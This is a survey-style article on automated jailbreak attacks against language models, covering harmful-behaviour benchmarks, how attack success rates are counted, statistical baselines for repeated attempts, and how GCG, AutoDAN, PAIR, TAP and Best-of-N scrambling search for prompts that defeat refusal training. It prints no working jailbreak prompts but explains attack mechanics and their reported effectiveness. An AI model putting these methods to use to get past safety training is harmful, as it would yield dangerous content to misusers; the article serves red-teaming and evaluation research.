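# Iterative and combined automated jailbreak attacks on harmful-behaviour benchmarks

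## Benchmarks, success rates and types of attack

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse, such as a request for malware or a scam email. An automated jailbreak attack is a program that searches for such prompts. Researchers test these programs on a target model using fixed lists of harmful requests, called benchmarks, and report the success rate, which is the share of requests on which the attack succeeded. A judge, which may be a simple rule, a trained classifier or another language model, decides whether an answer counts as a success. Published success rates for the same target range from near zero to near 100%, and much of that variation comes from how many tries the attack had and how it used them.

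### Why a model trained to refuse still answers

Developers add refusal training after the model has learned a great deal from general text, including how to write scam emails. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two ways in which this training fails, and later papers mostly repeat its explanation.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" proposes two reasons why jailbreaks work. The first is "competing objectives". Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can set these goals against each other. For example, a prompt can demand that the answer open in an agreeable way. The demand looks harmless, and training penalises the model for refusing harmless instructions. The second is "mismatched generalization". General training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in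 a rare language without having learned to refuse it.

Qi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that standard safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens (word fragments) of an answer, so an attack that gets past the opening words meets little resistance. This weakness seems to come from the usual training method rather than from language models themselves. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard one between the 20th and 100th tokens.

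*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the two failure modes as a prominent hypothesis for why jailbreaks succeed, but calls the exact reasons "insufficiently understood". Under this hypothesis, as *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) explains, a model may resist two techniques separately and still fail against both together, because the combination is further from anything in its safety training.

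### What automation adds, and what access it needs

People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand and traded the good ones online. Writing them takes effort, and even a popular one does not keep working on every model. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) tried the most popular template from one sharing site on 100 requests. It succeeded on 90% of them against Vicuna, an open chatbot model, and on none against Meta's Llama-2 or OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They thought OpenAI had probably patched its models against the template.

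In an automated attack, a program rather than a person searches for any prompt for which the judge accepts the target's answer. Two early programs appear throughout the literature.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which appends a short string of tokens, often gibberish, to the request. At each step, GCG uses the model's gradients to shortlist replacement tokens likely to make the model begin its reply by agreeing, tests a batch of candidates, and keeps the best. A typical run has 500 steps with 512 candidates each, or about 256,000 evaluations per request.

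*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which writes its attacks in ordinary sentences. A second language model, the attacker model, writes a prompt, the target answers, and the judge scores the answer. If the attempt fails, the attacker model receives the prompt, answer and score, and tries again.

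GCG needs white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights or gradients. PAIR needs only black-box access, which means sending prompts and reading answers as any customer of a hosted model can. Some attacks need an intermediate level of access because they use the token probabilities that certain services report. To attack a closed model without white-box access to it, a transfer attack optimises a prompt on an open model and then sends it to the closed one. White-box access also allows attacks that don't change the prompt. *Activation Surgery* (Jenny, Dentan and colleagues, 2026) overwrites the model's internal activations while the model processes the request.

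The distinction matters when counting attempts, because a company can limit how often a customer queries its hosted model, but no one can limit how often an attacker queries a model after downloading its weights.

### AdvBench

Zou and colleagues built AdvBench in 2023 to test whether a single attack string could work across many requests. It has a set of harmful strings and a set of harmful behaviours phrased as instructions. An attack succeeds on a string if the model outputs it exactly, and on a behaviour if the model makes a reasonable attempt to carry it out. Nearly all later work uses the behaviours. Zou and colleagues describe 500 of them, but the released file has 520.

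AdvBench was built from 50 handwritten behaviours, shown five at a time to a chatbot without safety training, which produced ten more per round. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) compared every pair of requests and found that over 45% have a near-identical partner at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% are unique, against nearly 94% in an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The requests are also unevenly spread across topics. Jenny and colleagues used a language model to sort all 520 and put 45% under cyberattacks, 44% under misinformation and discrimination, and 11% under weapons and violence.

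Golchin and Wetter argue that the duplicates make models look safer than they are, but duplicates could bias a result in either direction, depending on whether the model refuses the repeated requests. They certainly reduce the number of independent tests, so the 520 requests provide much less information than 520 distinct ones would.

Chao, Robey and colleagues avoided the duplicates by using a 50-request subset, which has since become a minor standard. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues still used it in October 2026, in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. With only 50 requests, each one is worth two percentage points, and for a success rate near one half the sampling error alone is about 14 points in either direction, so small differences between attacks on this subset mean very little.

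AdvBench's wording is also unusually blunt. Golchin and Wetter had a language model rewrite the requests to remove alarming phrases but keep the intent and details. The average attack success rate across ten models rose from 3.86% to 87.54%. Some of the rewrites move the request into an invented setting such as a game world, which is itself a jailbreak technique, so the increase is not due only to AdvBench's blunt wording. Even so, a recent model's refusal of the original AdvBench requests is weak evidence that it is safe.

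### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

By early 2024, attack papers were hard to compare. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier work. They also found that the length of the answer passed to the judge, which nobody had standardised, could change the success rate by up to 30% under the keyword-matching judges then in use.

HarmBench has 510 behaviours: 200 standard ones in the style of AdvBench, 100 asking for copyrighted text, 100 that come with a supporting document, and 110 that come with an image. The behaviours also fall into seven subject categories, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and harassment. HarmBench reserves 410 behaviours for testing and forbids developers to tune attacks or defences on them. It fixes the answer length at 512 tokens, makes the target model's output deterministic, and supplies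 a trained classifier as judge. An attack counts as successful if the model clearly tried to comply, even if, for example, the malware it wrote would not run.

The requests with attached documents were meant to be harder to answer with a search engine. One author searched Google for answers to 20 sampled requests from each set and found them for half of the AdvBench sample and none of the HarmBench sample.

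JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories drawn from OpenAI's usage policies. Of these, 18% come from AdvBench, 27% from HarmBench and a related competition, and 55% are new. Each has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, which exposes defences that refuse everything. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues standardised the judge and the decoding settings, opened a public archive of successful prompts, and set up a leaderboard that records access level and average number of queries. They deliberately did not standardise attack code, because a good attack may need to change with the defence. Their default answer length is 150 tokens, which differs from HarmBench's.

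The choice of benchmark can affect success rates more than the choice of attack. Chao, Robey and colleagues reported that GCG succeeded against Llama-2 on 54% of the AdvBench subset and on 2% of JailbreakBench. The JailbreakBench paper attributes GCG's lower scores there mainly to harder requests and a more cautious judge.

All three remain in circulation. Golchin and Wetter counted over 5,700 papers citing AdvBench, HarmBench or their main derivatives. In 2026 AdvBench is still the default list for trying out a new attack:

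- Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Jailbreaking*, and Jenny and colleagues ran all 520 requests.
- *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception* (2026) pairs AdvBench with ClearHarm, a newer set limited to biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats.

Researchers more often use HarmBench as a held-out test or to build defences. *BadEngram* (2026) reports training on AdvBench and testing on HarmBench, after a check found little shared wording between the two. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends HarmBench especially for repeated rounds of safety training. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025) uses JailbreakBench's requests as training material for a defence. Nguyen and colleagues cite JailbreakBench as a shared framework, but ran their own experiments on AdvBench.

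### What an attack success rate counts

The headline number in nearly all of this work is the attack success rate, or ASR. Nguyen and colleagues write the common version like this, for *n* requests and at most *K* answers per request:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{J,K}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, t\le K_i : J(q_i,y_{it})=1\right]$$

Here *q_i* is a request, *y_it* is the target's answer on attempt *t*, and *J* is the judge, which returns 1 for a success. *K_i* is the number of answers the attack used on that request, often fewer than *K* because the attack stops once it succeeds. The bracket equals 1 if any answer was a success and 0 otherwise. This ASR is therefore the share of requests with at least one success, and a success on the 90th attempt counts as much as one on the first.

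Mazeika and colleagues define ASR differently, as the share of test prompts that succeed. Suppose an attack makes ten attempts on each of 100 requests and succeeds a total of 100 times. Its ASR is 10% if we count successful attempts. If we instead count requests with at least one success, its ASR is 100% if the attack succeeded once on every request, but 10% if it succeeded on every attempt for ten requests. Converting one figure into the other requires the full record of attempts. The two figures always agree when an attack submits only one prompt per request, though finding that prompt may have taken a long search.

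This has led to flawed published comparisons. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues. That paper reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG on a Llama 2 model. Huang's method generated eight answers under each of 49 decoding settings, 392 in total, and counted a request as broken if the best-scoring answer passed. GCG got one answer. Since the chance of at least one success grows with every try, the gap cannot show which method is better. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have counted GCG as successful if any of 392 strings, taken from the 500 it produced along the way, had worked. They also found that papers often leave their ASR ambiguous and omit its calculation from their code.

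Any reported ASR should therefore be accompanied by at least the unit it counts, the query budget (the most calls to the target allowed per request), and the judge, whose errors can change the ASR substantially.

### Four kinds of attack

A bookshop owner might train a chatbot never to reveal the murderer in a certain detective novel. The forbidden request would be "Who did it?"

In a single-shot attack, the attacker writes one prompt, sends it once and accepts whatever the model returns. The prompt might disguise the harmful question as part of a book-club quiz.

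In repeated sampling, the attacker sends the quiz prompt forty times. This can work because chatbots normally choose their words with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. A variant scrambles trivial details such as capital letters each time. In both versions, the attacker does not use earlier refusals to revise the prompt. HarmBench and JailbreakBench use deterministic settings by default, so an unchanged prompt should get the same answer every time. Tests run with those defaults therefore can't measure what plain repetition could achieve.

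In a refinement attack, an attacker model uses the chatbot's refusals to revise its prompts. If the chatbot replies that it cannot spoil the ending, the attacker model might ask instead which character is absent from the sequel. Each cycle of answer, score and revision is a refinement round. Real programs combine refinement with repeated sampling. PAIR's usual configuration runs 30 separate conversations of at most three rounds each, for a maximum of 90 queries. Thirty of those prompts are first drafts written without any feedback, so a high score for PAIR does not by itself show that the feedback helped.

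A combined attack uses two or more methods on the same request, in one of two ways. In a union, the attacker tries the quiz, then a translation into another language, then refinement, and succeeds if any one of them gets the name. In a composition, the attacker puts the quiz and the translation into the same prompt.

A union can never score below its best member on the same set of answers, but it uses more queries. A composition can use as few as one query, but its parts may interfere with each other. Order can also matter, so Bugnot and colleagues tested their twelve transformations in all 132 ordered pairs. They also checked whether both changes were still present in the final prompt, since the second can erase the first.

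In an early comparison, Zou and colleagues tested three GCG strings on 388 AdvBench behaviours. The models are long out of date, but the pattern is a useful illustration.

| Target model | Best single string | Composition (three strings joined) | Union (any prompt succeeds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.4% | 79.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 34.5% | 24.2% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 37.6% | 38.4% | 47.9% |
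| Claude 2 | 1.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 36.1% | 14.4% | 66.0% |

Joining the strings greatly raised the success rate against GPT-3.5 but lowered it against GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the longer prompt and replied with a request for clarification. The union's lead was guaranteed because the joined prompt was one of its four tries. The PaLM-2 row also includes some repeated sampling, because the authors checked eight answers from that model and counted a success if any of them complied.

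## What chance alone predicts when attempts are repeated

Before crediting refinement or combination with a higher success rate, a researcher needs to know what rate the same number of attempts would have reached by chance.

### One request, many independent attempts

Suppose that each attempt on a request succeeds with probability *p*, and that no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *K* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

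$$P(\text{success within }K)=1-(1-p)^K$$

Nguyen and colleagues use a 1% chance of success per attempt (*p* = 0.01) as an illustration. At that rate, 90 attempts produce at least one success about 60% of the time. PAIR's usual limit is also 90 queries, so if each of its first drafts had a 1% chance of breaking a request, PAIR would have to succeed more than about 60% of the time on that request to beat chance.

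The formula requires attempts that differ. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found that some of theirs did not, because they had sent a fixed prompt a hundred times to a model at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. They had in effect recorded one attempt a hundred times, so they reran the whole experiment at temperature 1. As a check, they recommend dividing the number of distinct answers to each request by the number of attempts. The result should be close to 1, unless a filter is returning the same stock refusal each time.

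At ordinary settings, a model's answers vary enough that repeating a prompt can change the result. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that testing each prompt only once misclassified 7.6% of prompts. Nguyen and colleagues got harmful answers to some requests by sending each one 100 times unchanged.

The formula also requires *p* to stay the same from one attempt to the next. It does not describe a refinement attack, which is designed to raise *p* over successive attempts, but it does give a baseline score that the attack must exceed to show that refinement helps.

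### When some requests are harder than others

A benchmark's success rate is an average over requests, so two benchmarks with the same single-attempt rate can have different rates after repeated attempts. For example, a uniform benchmark might have 100 requests with *p* = 0.05 each, while a mixed one has 50 requests with *p* = 0.10 and 50 that never break. A single attempt per request gives 5% on both. After 20 attempts, the uniform benchmark has reached about 64% and the mixed one about 44%, and the mixed one can never pass 50%.

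For a given single-attempt average, repetition gains most when all requests are equally hard. When they are not, many of the extra successes fall on requests that have already broken, and add nothing. (In mathematical terms, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K* is a concave function of *p*, so spreading out the values of *p* can only lower its average.)

A researcher who puts the average rate into the formula may therefore set the baseline too high. Suppose a refinement attack scores 55% after 20 queries per request on the mixed benchmark. The attack looks useless against the 64% baseline calculated from the average rate, but it beats the correct baseline of 44% and must have broken some requests that repetition alone never would.

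### Why failures can fall as a power of the number of attempts

Real benchmarks have a range of difficulties rather than one or two levels. A convenient model of that range is the beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β. Its average is α/(α + β), and a small α puts many requests close to zero. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, averaged the formula over this distribution. The expected share of requests still unbroken after *K* attempts is

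$$1-\mathrm{ASR}_K=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+K)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+K)}\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,K^{-\alpha}$$

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The approximation on the right improves as *K* grows.

The share of requests still unbroken after *K* attempts falls as a power of *K* because of the hardest requests. Those still unbroken are mostly requests with *p* below about 1/*K*. Near zero, the beta density is proportional to *p*^(α−1), so the share of requests with *p* below 1/*K* is proportional to *K*^(−α). Each request's chance of remaining unbroken still falls exponentially with *K*, but at any *K* some requests are hard enough that this chance has barely fallen.

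The table compares three benchmarks on which a single attempt succeeds 5% of the time.

| Spread of *p* | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests at 0.05 | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% | 100% |
| Half at 0.10, half at 0 | 5% | 20% | 44% | 50% | 50% |
| Beta with α = 1, β = 19 | 5% | 21% | 51% | 84% | 98% |

The three curves are nearly identical after five attempts but far apart after 100. α determines how quickly the beta curve approaches 100%. Once the number of attempts is large, doubling it roughly halves the remaining failures if α = 1, but removes only about a quarter of them if α = 0.4.

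A beta distribution gives no request a success probability *p* of exactly zero, so under this model every request breaks with enough attempts. If a given method can never break some requests, the model needs a separate share of requests with *p* = 0.

### Best-of-N Jailbreaking

Researchers saw the power law in data before anyone had explained it. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (December 2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues tested a very simple attack on 159 HarmBench requests. Their program scrambles letters, changes capitals at random and alters some characters. It sends the result to the model, has a classifier grade the answer, and repeats with new random changes until it succeeds or reaches a limit, which was 10,000 tries for text. The researchers read every answer the classifier flagged and counted it as a success if it contained any relevant harmful information, even if incomplete.

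The models are now well out of date, but the results showed that repeated sampling had to be taken seriously. With 10,000 tries per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests against GPT-4o, 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 50% against Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 52% against a Llama 3 model with circuit breakers, then one of the strongest open defences. Asking once in plain wording had succeeded on 0.6% of requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and none against Gemini 1.5 Pro. Much of the gain came in the first hundred tries, which reached 41% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on GPT-4o, where they cost about $9.

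The jump from 0.6% to 78% reflects changes in both the wording and the number of tries. Hughes and colleagues separated the two effects by also sending the plain requests 500 times. At the same number of tries, the scrambled text prompts succeeded on between 3.5 and 22 times as many requests as the plain ones, depending on the model.

The attack doesn't seem to work by finding a spelling that reliably succeeds. Successful text prompts produced a harmful answer only about 30% of the time when resent at temperature 1, and the researchers found no pattern that set these prompts apart from the failures. The attack also doesn't depend entirely on the model's randomness. At temperature 0, its success rate on text fell by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points, so changes to the prompt can provide much of the variation that repeated attempts need.

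For most models the results fitted the power law

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}_K)=aK^{-b}$$

When the success rate is close to 100%, −log(ASR) is almost the same as the failure rate, so this is nearly the beta result with *b* in place of α. Using only the first 1,000 tries, Hughes and colleagues forecast the success rate of text attacks at 10,000 tries with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Their forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates.

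They also tried composition, which puts the same prefix before every request and has the program vary both the prefix and the request. For GPT-4o and the Gemini models, a version of PAIR wrote the prefix. That failed on Claude models, so for those they used many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. With 100 examples, this prefix alone succeeded on 6.3% of requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

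Adding a prefix raised the final text success rate by 12 points on GPT-4o, 20 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 27 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack reached 74% after 274 tries with the prefix and about 6,000 without it. When *p* is small, multiplying *p* by 20 has about the same effect as multiplying *K* by 20, so the prefix had roughly the effect of making each try 20 times as likely to succeed. This comparison leaves out the effort of making the prefix, although the same prefix works for every request.

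### Forecasting from a small number of attempts

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) asked why the average followed a power law when simple probability predicts exponential improvement. They reanalysed the Best-of-N data and found that each request did improve exponentially. They then proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent *b* exactly when the density of *p* near zero is proportional to *p*^(*b*−1), as it can be for a beta distribution. Their result also explains an exception, Llama 3 8B, whose failure rate fell faster than any power law. The attack could break every request on that model within the budget, so there were no very hard requests to slow the average improvement.

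Knowing the cause allows better forecasts than drawing a straight line through the logarithms. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that the points on such a line all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and that some are much noisier than others. The early part of the curve may also have a different slope from the later part. Some of their straight-line forecasts gave success rates above 100%. They got better results by fitting a beta distribution to the number of successes on each request and making more attempts on the requests with the fewest successes. They checked this against 10,000 recorded attempts per item on AdvBench, a mathematics set and a programming set.

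Feng and colleagues fit the same kind of distribution, but start the forecast from the success rate already observed after *n* attempts:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_N\approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If attacks have succeeded on 60% of requests after 100 attempts each and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is about 84%. The method was tested on HarmBench with three attacks, two target models and two judges. Its forecasts of the success rate at 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts per request, were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points.

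The obvious alternative is to put each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K* and average the results. That estimate was off by 12 points, almost always too low, because it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable. A request with *p* = 0.001 will usually have no successes in 100 attempts, yet it has a 63% chance of at least one in 1,000. Using one average rate for the whole benchmark can therefore make a baseline too high, while assuming a zero success rate after a short run of failures can make it too low.

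The number of attempts can also change which attack looks best. Feng and colleagues attacked GPT-4.1-mini with random text changes and with ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write adversarial suffixes. ADV-LLM was ahead on a single attempt, but the random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts and led by 93% to 75% at 1,000.

There is a live dispute about whether the power law itself holds. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that adding an optimised attack string can make failures fall much faster, in proportion to

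$$K^{-\nu}e^{-\mu K}$$

The exponential part appears when even the safest request has some minimum chance of a harmful answer, which μ measures. Llama-3.2-3B showed this behaviour, while a stronger GPT model stayed close to a power law under attack.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the exponential part of the curve may come from the size of the benchmark. Any finite list of requests has a hardest one. Once attacks have succeeded on nearly all the others, the remaining failure rate depends on that request and falls exponentially. In Biroli's data, smaller random samples of requests switched to an exponential curve sooner, which fits the theory well. However, the experiment used random noise rather than optimised strings, so it doesn't settle whether optimised strings also change the curve in some other way. The cause hardly matters for the success rate on a fixed benchmark,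 but it matters a lot to anyone who wants to extend the curve to requests outside the benchmark.

Biroli also found no fixed exponent before that point. In tests with up to 10,000 attempts on each of 400 AdvBench requests, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after several hundred. The proposed replacement assumes a roughly log-normal spread of *p*, with fewer requests extremely close to zero than in a beta distribution. With data from at most 100 attempts, its forecasts of the share of unbroken requests were within a factor of about 1.2. The beta method was off by up to a factor of 2, and a plain power law by up to a factor of 20.

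These tests used two small open models, and most of the tests added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt rather than to its letters. The main judge was also poor, because human reviewers agreed with only 14% of the successes they checked. The forecasts were still accurate with a stricter judge, so the shape of the curve is more believable than the success rates.

These methods work poorly when the risk is very rare. At *p* = 0.0001, 500 ordinary samples will usually contain no success. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method for such cases, which samples from a deliberately less safe version of the model and then reweights the answers to match the original. It needs white-box access. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) look at the number of different prompts rather than repeated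 attempts at one request. From 900 prompts, they forecast how dangerous the worst of 90,000 would be, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

### What a union of attacks can reach

Chance also sets a baseline for trying several methods. If one attack breaks a share *a* of requests, another breaks a share *b*, and both succeed on a share *c*, then together they break *a* + *b* − *c*. Because *c* can't exceed the smaller of *a* and *b*, the combined rate lies between the better attack's rate and the sum of the two, with a ceiling of 100%.

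If two attacks each succeed on 40% of requests, the share broken by at least one of them can range from 40%, when they break the same requests, to 80%, when they have none in common. If their successes are independent, both attacks succeed on 16% of requests and at least one succeeds on 64%. The range widens quickly with more attacks. Ten attacks that each succeed on 10% of requests could together break anywhere from 10% to 100%, or about 65% if they are independent.

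The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K* also gives 64% for two tries at *p* = 0.4. If all requests were equally hard, running the same attack twice with fresh randomness would work as well as adding a different one. A union of 64% therefore does not prove that two attacks have complementary strengths.

In practice, some requests are probably hard for most attacks, which lowers the union. Suppose two attacks each have an 80% chance on the same half of the requests and no chance on the rest. Each still scores 40%, but their union reaches only 48%, even if their results on each request are independent. Hughes and colleagues found that requests broke in a similar order across most models, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. That compares models rather than attacks, but it suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the requests themselves.

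To show that the variety of attacks helped, an experiment has to run each attack alone with the union's whole query budget and check whether the union still has a higher success rate.

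## Experiments by attack developers: success over refinement rounds

Most published success rates for iterative attacks come from the attacks' developers. In a typical paper, they run their new attack on a benchmark until it succeeds or reaches its limit, run one or two earlier attacks, and report that the new one did better.

All of these attacks are search procedures. Each keeps a state, such as a prompt or a set of prompts, proposes changes to it, scores the results, and repeats until it meets a stopping rule. Later papers mostly build on four early designs or use them as baselines.

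| | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | One string of 20 tokens | A population of readable prompts | 30 separate conversations with an attacker model | A tree of prompts, cut back to the best 10 each round |
| Proposal | Replace one token | Exchange sentences and words between prompts, or rewrite them | Attacker model revises its last prompt | Attacker model writes four revisions of each prompt |
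| Score | Probability that the target opens by agreeing | The same probability | Judge's verdict, yes or no | Judge's mark from 1 to 10 |
| Stops when | It has taken 500 steps | The answer has no stock refusal phrase, or the rounds run out | The judge accepts an answer, or three rounds pass | The judge gives a 10, or ten rounds pass |
| Access needed | Weights and gradients | Token probabilities | Answers only | Answers only |
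| Typical cost per request | About 256,000 evaluations | About 12 minutes on one graphics processor | At most 90 queries | 12 to 29 queries on average for most targets |

### GCG: replacing one token at a time

GCG scores a string by how likely the target is to open its reply with a chosen agreeable phrase. If *x* is the full prompt and *y*₁ to *y_H* are the tokens of that phrase, the search tries to minimise the loss

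$$\mathcal{L}(x)=-\sum_{j=1}^{H}\log p(y_j\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})$$

At each step, GCG uses the gradient to shortlist 256 tokens for each of the string's 20 positions. It draws 512 candidates at random from those lists and calculates the true loss of each, because the gradient treats tokens as if they could change gradually and is only a rough guide. GCG also benefits from considering every position at each step, whereas AutoPrompt, an older method, picks one in advance. With the same number of candidates per step, Zou and colleagues got Vicuna to output 88% of AdvBench's harmful strings exactly using GCG, against 25% using AutoPrompt.

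On 100 AdvBench behaviours, GCG succeeded on 99% against Vicuna and 56% against Llama-2 when it optimised a separate string for each request. A single string optimised on 25 requests did better against Llama-2, succeeding on 84% of 100 new requests. The researchers started optimising this string on one request and added another each time it worked on all the earlier ones.

Extra optimisation steps can make a string less effective against models it was not optimised on. In one 500-step run on four open models, success against closed models rose during the first half and then declined, although the loss on the open models kept falling. The string had probably become too specialised to the open models.

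The loss is also an imperfect guide to success with the original target phrase, since a model may open with that phrase and then refuse. *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Jia, Pang and colleagues, 2025) therefore changed the phrase. It also started each search from a string that had worked on an easier request and allowed several tokens to change in one step.

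On Llama-2, with a limit of 1,000 steps for both methods, multi-token steps had a success rate of 72%, compared with 54% for ordinary GCG, and needed an average of 418 steps instead of 510. A step took about 5.5 seconds with either method, so extra computing time does not explain the gain. With all three changes, the success rate was close to 100% on the four models tested.

### AutoDAN: recombining readable prompts

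Filters can easily spot GCG's gibberish. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used a genetic algorithm to search for prompts that read like ordinary text. The search starts from a handwritten jailbreak already circulating online. A language model rewrites it many times to create the first population.

Each prompt's fitness is the log-probability of an agreeable opening to the model's reply, as in GCG. The fittest prompts pass unchanged into the next round. The algorithm fills the remaining places by choosing parents at random, with a bias towards fitter prompts, and swapping sentences between them. A language model then rewrites some of the offspring. Between these rounds, the algorithm scores each word by the average fitness of the prompts that contain it and replaces near-synonyms in other prompts with high-scoring words.

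Against Llama-2, AutoDAN succeeded on 61% of the 520 AdvBench requests, GCG on 45%, and the original handwritten prompt on 2%. These figures count any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. When a GPT model checked whether the answers addressed the request, AutoDAN's rate was 66% and GCG's was 43%. The researchers removed Llama-2's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and report that AutoDAN performed poorly when Llama-2 had a strong one.

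The increase from 2% to 61% is weaker evidence for genetic search than it appears, because the handwritten prompt got one attempt per request while the search tried a whole population of prompts over many rounds. Liu and colleagues also added the parts of AutoDAN one by one. A basic genetic search without the handwritten prompt reached 27% on Llama-2. Starting from that prompt raised the rate to 42%, rewriting by a language model raised it to 56%, and the word-level search added the last five points. Most of the gain over the basic search therefore came from better candidate prompts. All of these tests kept selection by fitness, so they cannot show how much random rewriting would have achieved alone.

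### PAIR: letting the attacker model see its failures

In PAIR, the attacker model receives all its failed attempts, but the target receives only the latest prompt, in a new conversation. Before writing a new prompt, the attacker model must write down how the last one could be improved. Its system prompt varies between its conversations and is based on role-play, logical argument or appeals to authority.

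Chao, Robey and colleagues published results on JailbreakBench in 2024, using the open model Mixtral as attacker and the safety classifier Llama Guard as judge. They reported success on 88% of requests against Vicuna, 73% against Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4. The rates were 4% or lower against Llama-2 and two early Claude models.

The "twenty queries" in the paper's title refers only to successful searches, which took 23.7 queries on average against GPT-4. If every failed search used all 90 of its allowed queries, the average over all requests was about 58 queries, and the attack used about 121 queries for each successful jailbreak, including those spent on failed searches.

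In the developers' data, later rounds appear to have contributed little. In a test on Vicuna with conversations of up to 12 rounds, the attack was most likely to succeed on the first query, which uses no feedback, or the second. With more than 50 rounds, results got worse because the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. The researchers therefore chose 30 short conversations instead of a few long ones.

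They also left out the written assessment, and the success rate on Vicuna fell from 93% to 87%. But the standard version had scored only 88% in another of their tests with the same attacker and target, so the six-point drop may be variation between runs. The opening approach seems to have mattered much more, as role-play instructions alone accounted for 82 of the 88 successes on Vicuna.

### TAP: branching and pruning

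Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) extends PAIR by following several revisions of a prompt and abandoning weak ones. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, in *Tree of Attacks*, describe a round as follows:

1. The attacker model writes four revisions of every prompt still in the tree.
2. An evaluator model deletes revisions that no longer ask for the original harmful content.
3. The program sends the remaining prompts to the target, and the evaluator marks each answer from 1 to 10.
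4. If no answer gets a 10, the program keeps the ten prompts with the highest marks and starts another round.

The second step saves queries because the evaluator runs before prompts reach the target. It also addresses a common fault in refinement, where the attacker model avoids a refusal by generating a harmless request.

On the 50-request AdvBench subset, TAP succeeded on 94% of requests against GPT-4o, compared with 78% for PAIR, which was then the best black-box method. It also used fewer queries, averaging 16.2 to PAIR's 40.3. The gap in success is eight requests, which would be weak evidence alone, but TAP had larger leads on GPT-4 (90% to 60%) and GPT-4 Turbo (84% to 44%). Against Llama-2, it succeeded on only 4% of requests. GPT-4 judged success in all these tests. The researchers also graded answers themselves, without knowing which attack had produced them, and reached similar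 conclusions.

The saving in queries partly follows from the higher success rate, because a successful search stops early and a failed one runs to its query limit. PAIR's limit in this experiment seems to have been 60, since it failed on every request against Llama-2 and averaged exactly 60.0 queries. TAP must have had a much higher limit, because it averaged 116.2 queries against Claude 3 Opus. TAP's success rate on that model was 60%, compared with 24% for PAIR, but it used more than twice as many queries.

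Mehrotra and colleagues tested branching and pruning separately on GPT-4 Turbo:

| Version | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without deleting off-topic prompts | 72% | 55.4 |
| Without branching, repeated up to 40 times | 48% | 33.1 |

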